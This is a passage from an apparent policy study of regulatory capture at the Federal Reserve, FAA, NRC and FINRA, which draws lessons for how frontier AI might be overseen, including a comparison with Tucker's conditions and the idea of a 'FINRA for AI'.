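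*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries and found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Political control made little detectable difference to growth or unemployment. Independence therefore seemed to lower inflation without harming the rest of the economy, and governments around the world made their central banks independent during the 1990s. Mankiw's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence* reproduces the chart for economics students, with inflation averaged over 1955 to 1988.

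The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists weaknesses in the evidence. Researchers had to turn the wording of statutes into numerical scores. They also mixed years of fixed and floating exchange rates, although a country that pegs its currency to another's has to accept roughly that country's inflation, regardless of its own central bank's statute. And independence may be only the immediate cause of low inflation, with some deeper cause behind both.

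Posen argued that the deeper cause was the financial industry. Lenders lose when inflation erodes the value of what borrowers owe them. Between 1962 and 1985, American bank shares fell more than most others when inflation rose unexpectedly. Bankers also have better access to policymakers than other people harmed by inflation, such as pensioners and small savers. They provide much of the advice governments receive on monetary policy, hire former central bank officials and supply some candidates for governor. A bank lobby cannot negotiate the price level with a minister, so it supports a central bank that will keep prices stable, and defends the central bank when disinflation becomes painful.

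To test this, Posen gave each country a score for how effectively its financial industry could oppose inflation:

- One point if banks could also deal in securities or insurance, since a single industry with shared interests organises more easily than several rival ones.
- One point if a body other than the central bank supervised the banks, or half a point if the two shared the job.
- One point if the country was a federation, where in his view nationally organised groups had more influence on national questions.
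- A deduction of up to one point for a parliament split among many parties, which gives more openings to local interests.

Among seventeen rich countries from the 1950s to the 1980s, those with higher scores on Posen's measure tended to have more independent central banks and lower inflation. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between countries, went with annual inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. When Posen included both the score and the central bank's legal independence in one calculation, independence no longer predicted inflation. The pattern weakened but remained when he added fifteen developing countries.

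This is strong evidence that legal independence does little alone, but weaker evidence that bankers were the cause. Posen measured only features of a country that should make bankers' lobbying effective, not what bankers wanted or how hard they lobbied. Germany and Switzerland are federations with broad-based banks and low inflation, but their voters also dislike inflation intensely, which could explain the low inflation. The seventeen countries rarely changed their constitutions or banking laws, so four decades of data from each contain less independent information than the number of observations suggests.

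Posen also found that countries with independent central banks lost at least as many jobs as other countries when they brought inflation down, and seem to have lost more, although the standard theory implies they should lose fewer. If lowering inflation puts some people out of work, the decision to do it depends partly on whose interests count, and bankers have more influence over that decision than building workers.

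Brazil's banks had adapted to decades of very high inflation by investing in automation and branches that let them profit from money that was losing value daily. When the government introduced a stable currency in 1994, bank profits fell. A country like Brazil scored above average on Posen's index, but its banks had no reason to want price stability, and he expected them to use their influence against it. An agency that relies on a single industry therefore has that industry's support only while their interests coincide.

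By Carpenter and Moss's test, the alliance between bankers and central banks is usually not capture, because the public also benefits from stable prices, and central banks that keep prices stable are pursuing their legal goal. Some of the theory, though, comes close to recommending capture. Posen quotes the political economist Susanne Lohmann, who thought Rogoff's proposal might in practice mean "deliberately allowing the central banker to be captured by the financial community". The idea is defensible when bankers want what the law requires of the central bank. But in bank supervision, they want to hold less capital, take more risk and answer fewer questions from examiners.

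### Excessive deference in New York

Posen argued that if a central bank also supervises banks, bankers may lobby to weaken its powers over them instead of defending its independence. In his data on rich countries, inflation was about 2 percentage points lower where another body supervised the banks. If he is right, central bankers have a reason to supervise leniently to keep bankers' support, though his theory does not imply that they will.

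The Fed's supervision was weak in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when its reputation was at its height. A 1994 statute required it to ban unfair mortgage lending. Alan Greenspan, its chairman from 1987 to 2006, distrusted such rules, and the Fed wrote no broad ones until 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, privately and unsuccessfully urged him to send examiners into the banks' consumer-lending subsidiaries. Greenspan seems to have acted from a sincere belief in markets, and there is no proof that banks brought about the Fed's deference to them.

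In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study what the bank had missed, as Beim later told the Senate (Beim 2014). The New York Fed, one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks that do most of the Fed's supervising, oversees the largest Wall Street firms. Beim's team interviewed its staff and found that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reports that he concluded the institution discouraged independent thinking and that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down".

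One supervisor told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers seemed embarrassed by the remark and asked Beim to take it out of his report, but gave no argument for removing it, and he refused. The remark is one person's impression, and Beim put it in a footnote, but the officers' request is some evidence of the culture he was describing.

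The New York Fed then hired new specialist examiners. One of them, Carmen Segarra, joined in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues pressed her to soften that view. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. It denied that her finding was the reason, and the courts threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether she had been right about Goldman.

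Beim's diagnosis resembles Kwak's cultural capture, since the supervisors seem to have deferred to banks without being bribed or threatened. But he also found that they feared acting without agreement from above, which could slow even an agency with no sympathy for banks. Both explanations came up again after the next large failure.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and 94 per cent of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Fed raised interest rates in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw $100 billion more when regulators closed it.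 The two sums together were about 85 per cent of its deposits.

Fed examiners had foreseen much of this. The Federal Reserve (2023) published an internal review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, seven weeks after the failure. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. But the warnings had few consequences. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, SVB had broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, while examiners kept rating its management of that risk satisfactory. They told the bank in November 2021 that its planning for withdrawals was below expectations, yet kept its overall liquidity rating in the satisfactory range. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its management, and the bank failed before they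 delivered it.

Barr's team gave two kinds of reason. First, supervisors tended to seek consensus and gather more evidence, and responsibility was divided between the San Francisco Reserve Bank and the Fed's board in Washington. Second, policy had changed. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for banks below $250 billion in assets, and the next year the Fed, under vice chair Randal Quarles, relaxed its own rules for banks of SVB's size. Closer supervision now began at $100 billion instead of $50 billion, which delayed it for SVB by at least three years. Under the old liquidity rule, SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to act.

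Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising a bank. No written policy required this. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* adds that supervisors did not want to seem to be applying large-bank standards early to a smaller bank, "in light of policymaker directives". Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. In 2021 staff dropped a planned agreement on SVB's information technology because they did not expect policymakers to pursue it.

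Others read the same record differently. A witness in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had focused on processes instead of the risks that mattered, and that Barr had wrongly blamed his predecessors. The Fed's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) emphasized that supervision had not adapted as the bank grew. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) noted that the inspector general's account, unlike Barr's, did not treat a less assertive culture under Quarles as a root cause.

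Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision under Trump, hired the consultancy Starling to re-examine the Fed's supervision of SVB. The journalist Liezel Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, describes the first findings, which Bowman announced on 18 September 2026. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but that a "long-standing culture of risk aversion" made examiners feel it was personally safer to do nothing than to be wrong. Bowman said the 2018 law had not caused the delays, and she cleared Quarles, noting that he had stepped down in October 2021. The Fed has not released the full report. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, reports that the findings so far reassess three earlier government reviews.

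Bowman's conclusions deserve some caution. She had voted for the 2019 changes, and Democratic senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to be closely connected to Quarles. Barr's conclusions deserve similar caution, because he was judging his own institution and blaming a predecessor from the other party. Quarles's departure date also proves little, because the rules he introduced stayed in force, and SVB would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024.

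The finding that examiners were timid is still credible, because Barr's team, Starling and Beim all reported it. Beim found it nine years before the 2018 law, so the law cannot have created the problem. Most likely, an already hesitant institution became even slower once its leaders wanted less pressure on banks. Bowman's remedy could also make examiners more hesitant. She has cut the supervision division by about 30 per cent, and now requires examiners to report each month any matter where they were unsure whether to act. These reports may expose hesitation, but they will go to leaders who some examiners may think are on the banks' side. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, senators have asked her about reports that she pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained.

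### Did independence cause the deference?

SVB is a poor example of bankers capturing supervisors directly. Barr's team found no unethical behaviour. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank until the day SVB failed, and American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports complaints that the official reviews had not looked closely enough at conflicts of interest. But Reserve Bank directors may not take part in supervision, and nobody has shown that Becker influenced an examiner. He had clearer success in Congress, which he had asked in 2015 to raise the size at which banks faced tougher rules. Many other regional banks wanted the same change, and legislators of both parties voted for it.

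The Fed's independence from presidents on interest rates did not extend to supervision. Congress let the president choose a vice chair for supervision, who serves a four-year term in that role, and policy now tends to change with the party in power. Because examiners' work is confidential, the people who notice a strict examiner are mostly bankers, and voters, newspapers and investors cannot defend that examiner as they might defend a strict interest rate decision.

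The evidence suggests that autonomy in one part of an agency's work does not make it firm in another. It does not show that the Fed gained its monetary independence in exchange for leniency toward banks. No document shows Fed officials making such a trade, and regulators with no power over interest rates were lenient too, among them the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and Britain's Financial Services Authority. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that an agency should combine separate jobs only if doing so brings a material benefit, and that each job should then have its own objective and committee. The Bank of England works this way, with different committees for interest rates and bank supervision, whereas at the Fed the same board of governors is responsible for both.

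### Why AI oversight fails Tucker's conditions

Tucker also thought that only certain conditions justify a democracy handing power to officials whom voters cannot remove. Central banks meet most of those conditions, but an AI regulator would meet far fewer.

| Tucker's condition | Setting interest rates | Overseeing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can set a goal that outsiders can monitor | Yes, an inflation rate | No agreed measure of safety |
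| Society's preferences are fairly settled | Mostly, since few people want high inflation | No, people disagree about how much risk to accept for faster progress |
| Politicians would find it hard to stick to the policy themselves | Yes, because of the inflation bias | Probably, because a delay has visible costs and its benefits are hard to see |
| The tools are likely to work | Broadly, though with long delays | Uncertain, as tests may miss what a model can do |
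| Officials need not make large choices about values or about who gains and loses | Disputed, as Posen's work shows | Hard to avoid if the regulator can block a product used across the economy |
| Legislators can oversee the agency | Yes, through hearings and published data | Difficult while most experts and evidence are inside the companies |

The third row is the best argument for insulating an AI regulator from politicians. A government that has promised to hold back unsafe models will be tempted to let one through when a rival country is about to release its own, just as a government that has promised low inflation is tempted to cut interest rates. Companies that expect the government to give way will invest less in safety, and the promise will achieve little.

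The first row is the most serious failure. A central bank can be close to bankers, but if it lets inflation rise to please them, the price index will show it within months. No comparable figure would show that an AI regulator had become too lenient. A year without a disaster might mean that the regulator did well, that it was lucky, or that the models were not dangerous. Without a measurable goal for the regulator, critics would also struggle to meet Carpenter and Moss's first requirement for proving capture. In this respect, frontier AI oversight is much more like bank supervision than monetary policy. SVB's published accounts showed large unrealised losses on its bonds in 2022, but its examiners' ratings were confidential, so outsiders could not see that the Fed still rated its liquidity satisfactory.

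Financial stability has the same problem, and Tucker proposed that legislators decide how severe a shock the banking system must survive and that regulators design their rules to meet that standard. Legislators could do something similar for AI by requiring, for example, that a model's safeguards against helping to build biological weapons withstand a team of skilled attackers for a stated number of hours, and that the results be published. Such a standard would cover only dangers that somebody had already thought of, and companies would learn to pass the test. The regulator would also have a reason to neglect whatever the standard left out, much as FDA reviewers under deadline seem to have hurried the last stage of their work. But outsiders could at least check whether the regulator had done the part of its job that legislators had defined.

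## Aviation and nuclear regulators that relied on their industries

Examiners at the Federal Reserve knew about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but were slow to act. With the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months, key officials did not understand what the aircraft's most dangerous feature could do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, must certify the design of any new type of airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, a gatekeeping power much like the Food and Drug Administration's. But the FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees.

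### Why Boeing employees do the FAA's work

Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, the FAA lets a company set up an internal unit whose members act on the agency's behalf. They examine designs and test results and decide whether these meet federal rules. During the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing paid and supervised these unit members, who were called "authorised representatives". The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep the novel and safety-critical ones for itself.

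The engineers who built a new flight computer know more about it than anyone else, and their company holds the test data. The FAA would need a far larger staff to repeat their work, so it delegates some of the certification to manufacturers. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. The results looked excellent, with one passenger death on American airlines in some 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018.

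Before the FAA changed the system in 2005, it appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), Boeing chose its own representatives, who communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly to limit the number of enquiries the specialists received. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that reviewed the MAX for the FAA, later found that this arrangement kept representatives from raising concerns freely with the agency. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for some 1,500 representatives.

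In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The share was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. The choice of tasks is more worrying. The FAA at first kept the safety assessments that covered the flight-control software later involved in both crashes, but it handed them to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before it approved the aircraft in March.

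### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX was an update of a 1967 design, with larger engines in a new position that changed how it handled close to a stall. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor near the nose showed the aircraft pitching too steeply into the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. An earlier version of MCAS, on a refuelling tanker Boeing built for the Air Force, used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

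Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. Counting Southwest's orders and options, this could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees recorded their worry that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. An authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

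In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Hours after managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

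| Fact about the MAX | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS existed | Staff mentioned it by name to the FAA and sometimes called it new | Several offices knew, but none treated it as a priority |
| The 2016 redesign made it more powerful | Senior managers approved the change | Test pilots knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not |
| It relied on one sensor | A representative asked in 2015 whether this was a weakness | The certification papers did not make it clear |
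| A Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four representatives knew | Boeing has no record of telling the agency |
| An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on over 80 per cent of the fleet | Boeing knew from August 2017, and a representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020 | Officials learned of it after the first crash |

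Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyer wrote to the committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly disclosed the software to American and foreign regulators. This seems to be true, but the international panel found that the information had reached separate FAA offices in fragments, so nobody understood the whole. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the FAA conceded its offices had communicated badly with each other. The agency wrote 88 "issue papers" on unusual features of the MAX and none specifically on MCAS. The panel thought that specialists who understood the software would probably have demanded one and then noticed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the aircraft's pitch.

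The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, cites the Transportation Department's inspector general in explaining why the FAA did not look at MCAS. The FAA relies on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one. The FAA could therefore concentrate on the riskiest features only if Boeing told it which they were. No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result.

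### Two crashes and a charge of capture

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Days later, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines warnings that did not mention MCAS by name.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

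The House committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they attributed to regulatory capture. Their best evidence came from career FAA staff, who described managers siding with Boeing against the agency's specialists in disputes over rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on the larger 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought that outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this affected safety. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered had perceived "undue pressure".

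Personal ties were also close. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on its certification process, and the agency set up a committee co-chaired by Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager, and a Boeing employee from the company's ODA programme. The FAA expanded delegation after the committee reported. Bahrami then worked for the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. Nine months after the second crash, he told the House investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate of 15 further crashes.

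Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a defined public interest, which airworthiness rules supply, and the 2013 minutes show unusually clearly what Boeing employees intended. But their plan was to keep the FAA from looking closely, and a regulator that lacks the facts has not necessarily sided with the industry. The disputes over rudder cables and lightning protection did not involve the causes of the crashes, but they are closer to capture because FAA managers heard both arguments and preferred Boeing's.

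The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. The evidence supports a charge of capture against some FAA managers, but the agency's failure to catch the problems with MCAS had more to do with its dependence on Boeing for information.

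In a separate inquiry under a Republican chairman, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests while deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Everyone involved knew by then what MCAS could do, so ignorance cannot explain what happened in the tests.

### What the 2020 law changed

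Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* in December 2020. Its section on disclosure requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that acts on the controls without a pilot's command. Another section limits what the FAA may delegate. The law also tries to make the representatives more independent:

- **Appointment:** The FAA must approve or reject each one, although the U.S. Code allows a company to appoint someone conditionally for up to 30 days.
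- **Contact:** FAA safety advisors deal with them throughout certification, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*.
- **Pressure:** The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* notes that the law bans companies from putting undue pressure on them or giving them unrelated work that conflicts with their duties.

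These changes address what went wrong with MCAS, but Boeing still employs the people who judge its aircraft. Earlier promises of independence had limited effect. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA programme would not advocate for the company. In January 2019, between the crashes, the programme's deputy head wrote to the FAA to argue for the lowest level of pilot training on MCAS, which could be done with printed material. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open. One is that the FAA update its rule on adding new technology to old aircraft models, as Boeing did with the MAX.

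Boeing has since regained much of its authority over production. Before an airline can fly a new aircraft, it needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that the aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority for three years, and that September it let the company issue some certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA (2026) said that Boeing and its own inspectors had found comparable production quality over eight months, and it let Boeing issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

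There is a reasonable argument for this decision. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA had issued every MAX certificate itself since 2019, so its own final check missed the fault. Inspectors may do more good earlier in the manufacturing process, where the FAA says it will now send them. But similar results in alternate weeks are weak evidence of how carefully Boeing will check once its work is no longer compared with the FAA's.

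The FAA seems to have kept closer control over design. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments (FAA, 2026). The agency can evidently do more of this work itself, at least for an aircraft under this much scrutiny.

### Promoting and policing nuclear power

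The FAA's trouble with Boeing came mainly from dependence on the company's knowledge. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had an additional problem, a double mandate. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging them and protecting the public from their reactors. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, also wanted reactors built.

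The conflict affected what the AEC told the public. In 1965 it revised an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and found that the consequences could be much more severe, but it did not publish the revision until 1973. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its proposed safety rules. By then environmental groups and many members of Congress no longer trusted the commission to judge its own programme.

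Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Its reactor development work went to a new energy research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, and its licensing and inspection work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), along with its regulatory staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when about half of a reactor core in Pennsylvania melted, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude persisted at the NRC.

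The accident also showed a weakness that the split had not addressed. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning did not go out. The NRC knew about the incident but missed its wider importance. At Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, another valve stuck open and operators made the same mistake.

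The best-known charge of capture against the NRC also concerns Davis-Besse. In 2001 the agency's staff suspected cracks in parts of the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the lid in one place, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses. But FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about its past inspections, so the staff were badly informed as well as too lenient.

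Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint. No reactor went from application to completion under the NRC until 2023, when the first of two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand explain much of this gap, and utilities were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. The clearer complaint is about cost. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent about $500 million getting one design through review. Applicants pay for the NRC's time by the hour, so a slow review costs them more, whereas the FDA can lose money when it misses deadlines.

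The NRC could be both too lenient towards existing plants and too slow with new ones. Closing a running plant costs its owner a known amount of money, while delaying an unfamiliar design mostly harms future customers, who will never know what they missed.

This reputation left the NRC with few defenders when politicians turned on it. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House cited none of these. It said that organisations work better when their leaders pull in the same direction. (The Supreme Court took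 up this kind of for-cause protection later that year in *Trump v. Slaughter*.)

Many nuclear companies wanted faster licensing too. Safety campaigners might have defended an independent commissioner, but many had spent decades accusing the NRC of serving the industry. The administration was now pushing the NRC towards promoting nuclear power again, without merging it back into an agency that builds reactors.

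### What splitting an agency can cure

A duty to promote an industry gives officials a reason to go easy on it. Relying on the industry for knowledge is a separate problem, because even the strictest officials may then not know about dangers they should act on. Giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies can end the conflict between those duties, but not the regulator's reliance on the industry for knowledge. Even after a split, old habits may take years to fade, and politicians can bring the conflict back.

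The FAA's history shows that a regulator can depend on the industry it oversees even when it has no duty to promote that industry. The agency once had a duty to promote air commerce as well as safety. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote air commerce and made safety the agency's highest priority. Two decades later, the FAA was relying on Boeing to tell it which parts of the 737 MAX were new.

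Separating a regulator from the agency that promotes its industry can deepen the regulator's dependence on that industry if the experts go to the promoting agency. When Congress split the AEC in 1974, the national laboratories went to the energy research agency. Congress anticipated this problem and gave the NRC its own research office, with access to those laboratories. The NRC could therefore test claims about reactor safety without relying entirely on manufacturers, although it still depended on plant owners for information about the condition of particular reactors.

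Reducing this dependence takes more than reorganising the regulator. A regulator needs engineers who can recognise an incomplete answer, the money to run its own tests, and a legal right to information that companies would rather withhold. It also needs direct contact with people inside companies who have doubts. A Boeing representative asked about the single sensor nearly three years before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, but the question stayed inside the company.

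The US Commerce Department's AI testing body, CAISSI (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), has both problems to some degree. The department promotes American business, and CAISSI sees unreleased models only if the companies let it. Moving CAISSI to another department would ease the conflict of aims but would not give its testers a right to see those models.

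## Industry-funded watchdogs and the plan for a "FINRA for AI"

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join it, pay its fees and hand over the records its examiners ask for, whereas AI companies can turn examiners away. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was studying a plan of its own.

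### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that sets and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under government supervision. It was formed in 2007, when the brokers' association, the NASD, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It covers more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists its main jobs as writing and enforcing rules, watching the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licensing brokers and resolving disputes.

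Member firms fund FINRA through fees that rise with their revenue, trading and number of brokers, so Congress has no vote on its budget. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects. Member firms elect seven governors to its board, three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large ones. But public governors, who cannot have material business ties to brokers, must outnumber industry governors, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

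FINRA can fine a broker, suspend them or bar them from the industry for life. It can also expel a firm, which usually puts the firm out of business. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation for misleading customers and for outages that locked them out of their accounts. FINRA cannot send anyone to prison, so it passes suspected crimes to prosecutors.

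The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises FINRA closely. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, can add or delete rules itself, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from the people FINRA punishes. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use that much government power without that review.

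### How well has FINRA policed brokers?

FINRA publishes each broker's disciplinary history in an online database. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to check how often offenders stay in the business, following about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, which the economists defined to include settled customer complaints as well as official sanctions. At some of the largest firms the share was above 15 per cent.

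About a third of the offenders were repeat offenders, and advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Around half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders. FINRA had all these records and the power to bar people, so it could have removed many more repeat offenders than it did. The study doesn't show that a government agency would have done better, and it was possible only because FINRA made the records public.

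Brokers could also have complaints erased. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that arbitrators in FINRA's own dispute system granted about 70 per cent of the erasure requests they decided. Brokers who had won an erasure were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later, which suggests that many of the erased complaints were justified. FINRA tightened its rules on erasure in 2023.

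The worst case comes from the NASD, FINRA's predecessor. In the early 1990s, share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, which kept the gap between the buying and selling prices of these stocks at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged prices lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth.

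The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules against the dealers, who had too much influence over it. That failure comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend another $100 million on market surveillance and gave the public a bigger share of its governing seats. The SEC was able to correct the problem partly because two academics could find the pattern in price data. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI models before release.

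The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008 but never uncovered his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history. FINRA and its predecessor, the NASD, had regularly examined Madoff's brokerage and missed it too.

### When companies police each other

Some industries have regulated themselves with better results. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect member plants and rates them. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute made plants safer because every utility knew that one more accident could destroy the industry. Utilities also had local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

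The institute still needed a government regulator behind it. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a harsh letter to the company's directors, and the utility's top executives left.

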